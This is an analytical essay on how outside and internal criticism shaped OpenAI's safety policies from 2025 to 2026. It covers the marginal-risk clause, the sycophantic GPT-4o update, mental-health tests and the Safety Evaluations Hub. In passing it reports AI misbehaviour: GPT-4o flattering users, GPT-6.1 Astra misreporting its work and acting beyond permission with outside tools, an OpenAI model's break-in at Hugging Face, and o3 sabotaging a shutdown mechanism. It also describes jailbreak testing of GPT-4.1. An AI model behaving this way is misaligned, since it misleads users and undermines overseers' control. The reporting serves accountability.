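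The increase is larger if other companies follow the same reasoning. Suppose OpenAI and four equally careful labs all relax their protections in this way. Each lab's change adds only about two percentage points, but an attacker who tries all six models, including the reckless rival's, succeeds about 54% of the time, up from 43%. Each lab could truthfully say that it had added little risk and was still far safer than the rival.

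The public acknowledgement could be very short. OpenAI does not promise to name the rival, describe the safeguard it is removing or give notice before the change. It also does not promise to restore the safeguard if the rival improves.

OpenAI would meet the last condition, since 5% is far below 40%. A rate of 39% would also meet it, although an attacker who tried both models would then succeed 63% of the time. Only the first condition would rule that out, so most of the protection depends on the word "meaningfully". The clause also does not specify who should receive the proof that OpenAI is more careful. The company might share it only with a government agency, and it would have a fair reason to withhold details of successful attacks.

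OpenAI might not need the clause. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group already takes other companies' dangerous models into account. A rival's release could lead the group to decide that lighter protections were enough, and section 4.2 does not require OpenAI to announce this. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a decision from an adjustment under section 4.3.

### Earlier exceptions and earlier advice

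The beta had no exception based on rivals' conduct. Its biological risk ratings did compare models with existing resources, but the examples were textbooks and search engines. In the change log for version 2, OpenAI says the new section helps "clarify our focus on marginal risk", which makes the policy sound older than it was.

Other companies had published exceptions before OpenAI did. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. In its October 2024 version, Anthropic went further and wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protections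 might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's exception is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival. But Anthropic promised to be more candid by acknowledging the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, whereas OpenAI has to acknowledge only the adjustment. Anthropic also promised to press the US government to regulate.

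OpenAI had certainly read Anthropic's policy, because it credits the policy in a footnote for the idea of paired reports on capabilities and safeguards. The drafters could therefore have drawn on Anthropic's exception too, but Section 4.3 has no such footnote, and OpenAI has not acknowledged using the exception.

ARC Evals, now METR, made the closest earlier request for openness in a September 2023 post on responsible scaling policies. The group considered what a lab should do if stopping would only let less careful rivals get ahead. It suggested that a lab could include an escape clause in its policy but should use it only after exhausting other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that continuing was no longer safe.

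Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, argued in 2024 for "if-then commitments", in which a company states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a given capability. A published exception fits this format, but the resemblance is too general to count as evidence that his argument influenced section 4.3.

OpenAI's 2023 beta links to the ARC Evals post in the passage where OpenAI credits other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, so someone at the company knew of the post sixteen months before version 2. But OpenAI did not put an escape clause in the beta, although the advice was recent. It added one only after Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published theirs.

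Section 4.3 only partly matches what ARC Evals recommended. ARC Evals wanted a lab to admit that it was doing something unsafe because the alternative was worse. OpenAI has to conclude that its change does not meaningfully increase the risk, so its announcement would probably be reassuring. ARC Evals was also advising all labs, and did so before OpenAI had a framework to criticise.

Competition is a simpler explanation for the exception itself. Among its reasons for the update, OpenAI listed the "growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" and their continual spread. With more developers, it is more likely that one will release something dangerous with poor protections, and a company that expected this would want room to respond. Anthropic's example explains the decision to publish the exception better than competition does, because OpenAI could have responded to a rival without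 announcing its terms in advance.

### The objections of April 2025, and a defence

The best-known objections came a day after publication. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. They did not mention OpenAI's conditions for doing so. The line they said had drawn criticism came from OpenAI's short summary, and the next sentence of that summary lists most of the conditions.

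Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was describing the industry's race to build AI that could replace humans, and did not discuss the terms of the clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a signal that none of the company's safety promises was "carved in stone", and argued that competitive pressure really governed its decisions.

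OpenAI had anticipated the complaint and wrote in the clause that it would stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That promise would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but several labs could keep the same promise while the total risk rose, as the hypothetical case shows.

Zach Stein-Perlman had harshly criticized other parts of version 2, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he called this clause good, and singled out the promise to stay more protective than the rival and to share information proving it. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective, but he thought a public promise was better than none, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

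This seems to me the stronger argument about publication. A company that cannot meet its own rule, and has no permitted exception, is tempted to reinterpret its test results or quietly change the rule. The clause lets it openly adopt weaker safeguards instead. The drawback is that a company is more likely to weaken its safeguards if admitting it has fewer consequences. Whether the clause helps therefore depends on how customers, regulators and employees would react to an announcement. Stein-Perlman also thought the framework too weak to constrain OpenAI much anyway. If so, an exception to it does less harm.

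Tegmark and Marcus were responding to a finished text, so their comments to Fortune cannot have caused it. Even if either had made the same points privately beforehand, he would have been arguing against the exception OpenAI adopted.

There is no sign that their objections later led OpenAI to change the clause. When OpenAI introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). When it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in September, it linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. By then, it had begun rewriting that framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December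 2026, so section 4.3 has apparently kept its original wording for more than nineteen months.

### Has OpenAI used it?

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. As written, the clause requires OpenAI to say publicly when it uses it, so the lack of an announcement is evidence that it has not. OpenAI could still have made allowances for rivals under section 4.2 without announcing them.

In its most prominent decisions of 2026, OpenAI tightened its precautions rather than relaxing them. It required stronger safeguards for Astra and increased security in its research environments, which it reported had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This does not fit well with Marcus's view that competition decides everything. But OpenAI was responding to its own model's abilities and its own security failure, so these decisions do not show what it would do if a rival cut corners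 on safety.

Such a situation may be getting closer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs predicted that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach the current frontier. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's monitoring and can usually train away its refusals. If someone released an open model with Astra's hacking ability, it would be hard to argue that the model had safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.

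### The proposal of shared limits

By 2026 OpenAI was also trying to deal with careless rivals by getting every leading lab to accept the same rules. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had suggested that the labs agree on shared safety principles. In August 2026, around the time of a pause in OpenAI's own training, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "tools for coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Lehane wrote three weeks later that technical work inside individual labs would not be enough, and that the industry needed shared standards for when to slow or stop.

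Pachocki then proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted industry-wide limits based on this measure. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

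A week later Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published the full proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They described competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, but also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

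The proposal addresses the same problem as section 4.3, that a careful company falls behind a careless one. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind. Section 4.3 lets OpenAI respond to a rival's weak safeguards by weakening its own, while the shared limits are meant to stop the rival from going ahead.

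The two executives also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They made no exception for a lab that refuses. The commitment covers only the loss of human control, so it would not settle whether OpenAI could relax its protections against a novice with a pathogen.

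Constantin noted that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a brief commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That judgment is premature because the proposal was presented as a starting point, but without a number or an inspector, the limits do not yet bind anyone. Agreement will also be hard to reach. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry, and it predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it was to get all the frontier developers to agree.

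Perplexity measures a model's general ability, while the Preparedness Framework covers specific dangers and the safeguards against them. Two labs could have the same score even if only one monitored its users closely. A limit on perplexity would therefore not prevent the situation described in section 4.3 unless the labs also agreed on which safeguards are sufficient. Until they do, the clause remains OpenAI's most specific public account of how it would respond to a less careful competitor.

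### Verdict on the marginal-risk clause

The claim that criticism led OpenAI to adopt the exception is **unsupported**. Tegmark and Marcus opposed the exception, and their objections came too late to have prompted it. Competition explains its adoption well. There is also no sign that their objections changed the clause afterwards.

The verdict on OpenAI's decision to publish the terms is **possible**. ARC Evals had recommended that labs be open about using an escape clause, and OpenAI had linked to that advice in 2023. But OpenAI's decision matches the advice only loosely, and Anthropic had already published a similar exception in a document that OpenAI cited. The verdict could rise to "probable" if a draft, or a statement from someone who worked on version 2, showed that OpenAI published the terms because outsiders had asked labs to declare their exceptions in advance.

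## New grounds for blocking a launch after the flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing version 2 of the framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed almost anything they proposed, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and that week it promised that bad behaviour by a model could block its launch in future. In October it added two mental-health topics to its standard safety tests.

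### How the update reached users

OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, is short and attributes the problem to relying too much on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, gives a much fuller account of the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

When OpenAI updates a model, it has the model write answers, rates them with several "reward signals", and trains the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened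 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.75. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.825 to 0.75, and training pushes the model towards flattery although nobody intended it.

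OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The offline tests, which use prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users had liked it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

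OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an older version, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and their findings make the decision look less innocent. They report that users who received the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The rate of return had become an important measure for the product team. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated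 users too much. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but some testers had apparently identified the fault by name. Both accounts can be true if the team raised the subject outside the formal tests. Even so, a reader of OpenAI's version would think the testers had only a vague unease about style.

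The withdrawal also fixed less than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, a version from late March that was itself sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### What OpenAI promised

In the second account, OpenAI described the tests that could block a launch until then as mostly concerned with direct harm by malicious users. It also tested models for deception and for hallucination, the confident invention of facts, but mainly to track progress. It announced these changes:

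- Someone must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block it.
- OpenAI will block a launch on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if A/B tests look good.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing will carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some models will go through an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try them and give feedback before launch.
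- Staff will improve the offline tests and A/B tests, add tests for sycophancy, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how they should behave.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

The promise to act on testers' concerns even when the numbers look good is the most demanding, because it would have reversed the April decision to launch. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour, how serious a problem had to be to block a launch, or whether it would announce a blocked launch.

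All these rules belong to OpenAI's general launch review and added nothing to the Preparedness Framework or its High and Critical thresholds. A chatbot that harms its users one at a time doesn't fit any of the framework's three tracked areas, and it could do a great deal of damage while falling far short of the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI treated the two reviews separately in its May account, listing "frontier risk" as its own check.

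Persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in version 2, was the framework's closest category to such behaviour. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) the next day that downgrading deception looked like a mistake, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Another critic told the magazine that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children. The category would probably not have stopped HH, which did not need to change users' minds because it agreed with what they already thought. But these critics were right that a policy about mass casualties leaves out serious harm to individuals, and they said so a week before the rollout. OpenAI addressed part of that gap through its launch review but did not restore persuasion to the framework.

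### Complaints, experts and overruled testers

Users' complaints best explain why OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly. Trial users had liked it, but once everyone had it, the most vocal users hated it. One mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI listed user feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend, and ended its first account by thanking "everyone who's spoken up about this".

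The complaints also contributed to the new rules. OpenAI's own measurements had favoured the update, so without the public reaction it would have had little reason to think the update was a mistake, at least within three days. But the complaints don't explain the content of the rules, because users who objected to the flattery wanted a less flattering chatbot and were unlikely to have a view on how much weight testers should have in a launch decision.

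Well-known people in the industry also objected. Before OpenAI withdrew the update, Emmett Shear, who had briefly been the company's interim chief executive, warned that training models to please people could lead to dangerous behaviour, according to Fast Feed's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, raised similar concerns. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that by 1 May Sam Altman had acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", and that experts were warning there was no easy fix.

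Experts may have had more effect on what OpenAI disclosed. On the day the second account appeared, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was delighted by it and called the first "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025). The timing is consistent with criticism having prompted the second account, but OpenAI may have planned a longer explanation anyway, since it had started investigating before the first came out. Outside experts can hardly have asked for the rule on testers' judgement, because OpenAI first made public that it had overruled its testers in the post that announced the rule.

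The failure itself, rather than criticism, could explain the new rules. A company that has to withdraw a product after three days has good reason to change how it approves products, whether or not anyone asks it to. OpenAI presented the rules as lessons from the launch. But the two explanations are hard to separate here, because OpenAI recognised the failure largely through users' complaints.

The testers' warning best explains the content of the rules. They said the model felt wrong, but OpenAI relied on favorable metrics and launched it. A week later, the company promised to put such warnings ahead of favorable metrics next time. It wrote that the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important" and that it should have paid closer attention. Unusually for internal criticism, OpenAI publicly described the warning and admitted that it had been wrong to overrule it.

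In its admission, OpenAI presents the decision as a difficult choice between user approval and professional taste, and doesn't mention that HH also brought users back more often. It also doesn't mention that a competitor, Anthropic, had developed the missing test for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, later wrote in a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that such a check would cost less than $10 in computing power. If he is right, OpenAI could easily have measured the behaviour that worried its testers instead of having to choose between them and the metrics.

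### The mental-health tests of October 2025

In its 2 May account, OpenAI said that it was researching emotional reliance but had not made this work part of the launch process. It also said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use would become a more important part of its safety work.

Almost six months later, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania, to its baseline safety tests for future models. It announced the change in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. OpenAI had long tested for suicide and self-harm. It defines emotional reliance as signs that someone has become attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being.

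OpenAI estimated how common each problem was among ChatGPT's users and compared its 15 August model with an update launched on 3 October. Automated graders scored each model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic.

| Topic | Users showing signs in a given week | Acceptable answers, August model | Acceptable answers, October model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
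| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

These percentages are small, but with 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers and used them both to train the model and to measure its progress, so high scores partly show that the model had learned what the graders were looking for. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired answers in mental-health conversations, a large improvement but smaller than the one in the test scores. The two results aren't directly comparable because they used different older models as the baseline. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about which answers were acceptable. OpenAI cautions in the document reporting the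 scores that the new tests may change.

Under the rules of May 2025, OpenAI can block a launch because of a poor result, but it has not promised to do so at any particular score. This is much looser than the biology threshold, where a High rating automatically requires safeguards.

### Lawsuits, regulators and Adler's demand for data

The October additions came during a period of heavy legal and political pressure.

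- 7 August 2025: OpenAI launches GPT-5 and notes in its system card that it is working on better benchmarks for emotional distress.
- 26 August: The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sue OpenAI.
- 5 September: The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI with concerns about safety, especially for young users.
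- 11 September: The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, orders OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers.
- 3 October: OpenAI launches the improved model.
- 14 October: Altman announces that OpenAI has "mitigated" the mental-health problems and will allow erotic content for verified adults.
- 27 October: OpenAI announces the new baseline tests.
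- The same week: Adler publishes his essay.
- 6 November: Two legal groups file seven more lawsuits.

The dates of the lawsuits come from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese list of incidents that draws on an Associated Press report. The plaintiffs who sued in November alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Those suits came too late to have caused the October change, and so did the additional suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October 2026.

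The Raine lawsuit did come early enough. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The Federal Trade Commission's order is also a fairly close match, because the agency asked about testing and OpenAI soon added tests. However, the agency's questions were about minors, and the new tests are not specific to them.

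But OpenAI had started the work before either of them. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) refers back to the August statement about benchmarks, which predates the Raine suit by 19 days. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, had told staff what his team was doing to make ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users. In an August post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental-health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, so it was evidently measuring such answers in some way by then.

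Earlier emails from users had prompted that work. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received many messages from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told The New York Times that these "got it on our radar". The senders were mostly enthusiastic, so their emails were evidence of a problem more than criticism of the company. The criticism came from journalists over the summer. By 30 July Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) was analysing OpenAI's conduct in response to an article by Kashmir Hill about users whom ChatGPT had sent "spiraling".

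OpenAI's employees had raised similar concerns years before. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher, tested how an early model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She said some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The long delay suggests that knowing about a risk was not enough to make OpenAI test for it before every launch.

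In its October announcement, OpenAI thanks mental-health experts and does not name any lawsuit, regulator or critic as a cause. After a California court had combined several of the cases, the company wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". This statement is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI is a defendant and admitting that a lawsuit had prompted a new safety test might help the plaintiffs.

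Adler wanted OpenAI to prove that it had solved the problems before allowing erotica. He also wanted it to publish regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter. He called the October statistics a small step, but objected that they included no earlier figures for comparison. OpenAI had cautioned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, so a quarterly report would be of limited use unless the company kept its definitions fixed or recalculated the old figures whenever it changed them. OpenAI's February 2026 update described new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new figures on how many users were in distress.

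### Launches stopped since then

The clearest sign that the May 2025 rules affect decisions came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two respects. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

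Deception was one of the four problems that OpenAI had named as grounds for blocking a launch, and Jain gave it as a reason for blocking GPT-6.1 Astra. The company gave up a better product, but it had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

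It's less clear that the lessons of 2025 led to the decision. The cancellation followed a summer of reports about AI systems acting outside their instructions, including an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. Earlier in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra had described an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. These more recent events would explain the decision even if OpenAI had never released HH. Jain also pointed to poor test results, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do if its testers were uneasy but the test results were good.

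Concerns about emotional reliance were also part of why OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's "adult mode", the erotic feature Altman had announced. OpenAI planned it for December 2025, delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that the company's advisers had warned that users might form unhealthy attachments. But investors also saw little profit in the feature, engineers struggled to filter out illegal content, and the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Adler had asked for something similar, but OpenAI had too many other reasons to shelve the feature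 for the decision to be credited to him.

OpenAI was still under pressure to keep users coming back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A warm, agreeable model would help meet that goal, so OpenAI could easily face the same choice it faced in April 2025.

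### Verdicts on the two changes

There is **direct** evidence that the testers OpenAI overruled influenced its new grounds for blocking a launch. The company described their warning, admitted that it should have listened and adopted a rule that would have blocked the update. Their influence is about as clear as that of the critics in the 2024 reversal over exit contracts, though here the critics were OpenAI's own staff. Influence from users' complaints is **probable**, since they exposed a fault that OpenAI's measurements had missed. Influence from outside experts is only **possible**, and the evidence that they affected how much OpenAI explained is stronger than the evidence that they affected the rules.

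It is **possible** that the Raine lawsuit, the regulators and the press influenced the mental-health tests of October 2025. OpenAI was already working on such tests, but the pressure may have led it to finish them sooner or apply them to every new model. Evidence that OpenAI changed its internal schedule after 26 August would raise the verdict on the lawsuit to "probable". The claim that Adler's essay prompted the tests is **unsupported**, because he was responding to statistics that OpenAI published with them.

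## Missing safety reports and the Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and faced complaints about it while also dealing with the flattering GPT-4o update. On 14 May it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for comparing its models' scores on safety tests. The hub looks like a response to criticism, because it appeared soon after the complaints and on the same day as a critical CNBC investigation. But a table of scores fell short of what critics wanted, which was a report on each model when it came out.

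### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI (2025) published a system card for GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February. The card described extensive tests and reported no significant increase in risk over existing models. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not require one because it was not a "frontier" model.

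This reply has some merit, because another round of tests for dangerous capabilities may reveal little about a model weaker than one OpenAI has already tested. But a model can be easier to misuse than its predecessor without being more capable, because its refusals may be weaker. CyberScoop reported that tests by SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their faults, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but OpenAI had published no safety report that readers could compare with the result.

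GPT-4.1 was also more than a minor revision. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

OpenAI did not clearly break its policy. Version 2 of the framework commits OpenAI to publication only for "major deployments", which leaves the company considerable discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies, gave OpenAI 64% for transparency about test results, behind Anthropic's 77% and ahead of Google DeepMind's 43%. The scores are based on what companies promise, so a company could get 64% while releasing a model like GPT-4.1 without a report.

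Other companies were having similar trouble. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager". Goldman wrote that OpenAI had also delayed cards, but her only OpenAI example, GPT-4.1, had no card.

Critics also objected that OpenAI had not run some safety tests on the final version of its o1 model. Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told CNBC that the company had tested near-final versions and that the later changes were too small to require new tests. He acknowledged that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

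### What the hub contained

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covered four kinds of result, all from tests of text conversations.

| Result | Test material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Requests for hateful content, illicit advice and other banned material, in a standard and a harder set | Whether the model avoids unsafe answers, and whether it still fulfils harmless requests |
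| Jailbreaks | StrongReject, an academic collection of known attacks, and prompts written by human testers | On StrongReject, safety against the most effective tenth of techniques for each prompt |
| Hallucinations | SimpleQA, with 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA, with questions about people | Accuracy and rate of invented answers, without web access |
| Instruction hierarchy | Conflicting instructions in the system message, the developer's message and the user's message | Whether the model follows the instruction with the highest priority |

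Some of these measures are stricter than they look. A model that refused everything would avoid unsafe answers perfectly but would fail the check on harmless requests. For StrongReject, OpenAI counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques tried on each request. If testers try 20 techniques on one dangerous request and two work, the model scores zero for that request, even though it resisted 90% of the attacks. This is sensible because an attacker needs only one technique that works.

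At launch the hub showed results for models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. OpenAI included some unflattering results, which it could have left out. One test measured whether models followed a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's. Scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.77, eWeek reported on 19 May, so the weakest model put the developer first in only about one case in seven.

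The hub had no results for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks. The jailbreak scores are relevant to all three, because a jailbreak is more dangerous if, for example, the model can help someone make a pathogen, but they don't measure such capabilities. OpenAI referred readers to its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments for that information. The joint system card for o3 and o4-mini, released the same week as GPT-4.1, included assessments in all three areas. GPT-4.1 had no system card, so readers could not find the same information about it.

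The hub's four categories were much narrower than the dangerous capabilities, alignment issues and emerging risks that Goldman said it covered. Later that month, for example, the research firm Palisade reported that o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. That result fit none of the four categories. The hub also had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had promised one less than two weeks before.

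OpenAI called the hub a "snapshot" that covered a subset of its tests. Engadget objected that the company both ran the tests and chose which results to share, so nobody could be sure it would disclose every problem. The same is true of system cards, but a card usually also includes OpenAI's interpretation of the results, which outsiders can dispute.

### The events of 14 May

CNBC published its investigation earlier that Wednesday. It reported that leading AI companies were putting products ahead of research, and quoted industry experts who were alarmed about safety. In a follow-up, which NBC Miami ran as *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice’*, CNBC reported that the hub came after the investigation and that it had contacted OpenAI and the other labs "well before" publishing.

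The exact time between the article and the hub is uncertain. *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), on the Nigerian edition of Investing.com, is stamped 17:36 with no time zone. That would be 12:36 in New York if the stamp is in Lagos time, and late afternoon if it is in New York time. Either way, OpenAI had at most a working day to react to the finished article. It already had many of the scores, because it used the tests internally and published results in system cards. But it still had to choose the tests, check the figures and build a page comparing several models, which would be hard to do in a few hours.

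CNBC's questions are a more plausible cause of the hub's launch than its article is. A company expecting a critical story has a reason to finish a transparency project, or to hold a finished one until the day the story appears. This would explain the launch date, but probably not why the hub exists, unless OpenAI built it very quickly after CNBC's first call.

The coincidence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI announces things often. It posted nine items on its Safety page over 24 weekdays in autumn 2026. At that rate, a critical article published on a random weekday would have up to a 38% chance of coinciding with one. OpenAI may have published less in 2025, which would make a coincidence less likely. NBC Miami noted that Meta, which CNBC had also criticised, made an announcement that Wednesday too. That announcement was about research on molecules and had little to do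 with the criticism.

OpenAI may also have had an internal reason for choosing the date. Neowin reported that the company launched the hub on the day it brought GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT. Until then only developers had been able to use the model. Now paying users could choose it, and free users would get its smaller version when they reached their GPT-4o limit. This would make the missing card more embarrassing, because version 2 was now in force and a launch in ChatGPT is easier to call a "major deployment". With the hub, OpenAI could publish at least some safety scores for GPT-4.1 on launch day.

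This is the best evidence connecting the hub with the earlier complaints, but it is circumstantial. OpenAI may simply have made two announcements on the same day, and it would naturally have included its newest models even if it had built the hub for other reasons.

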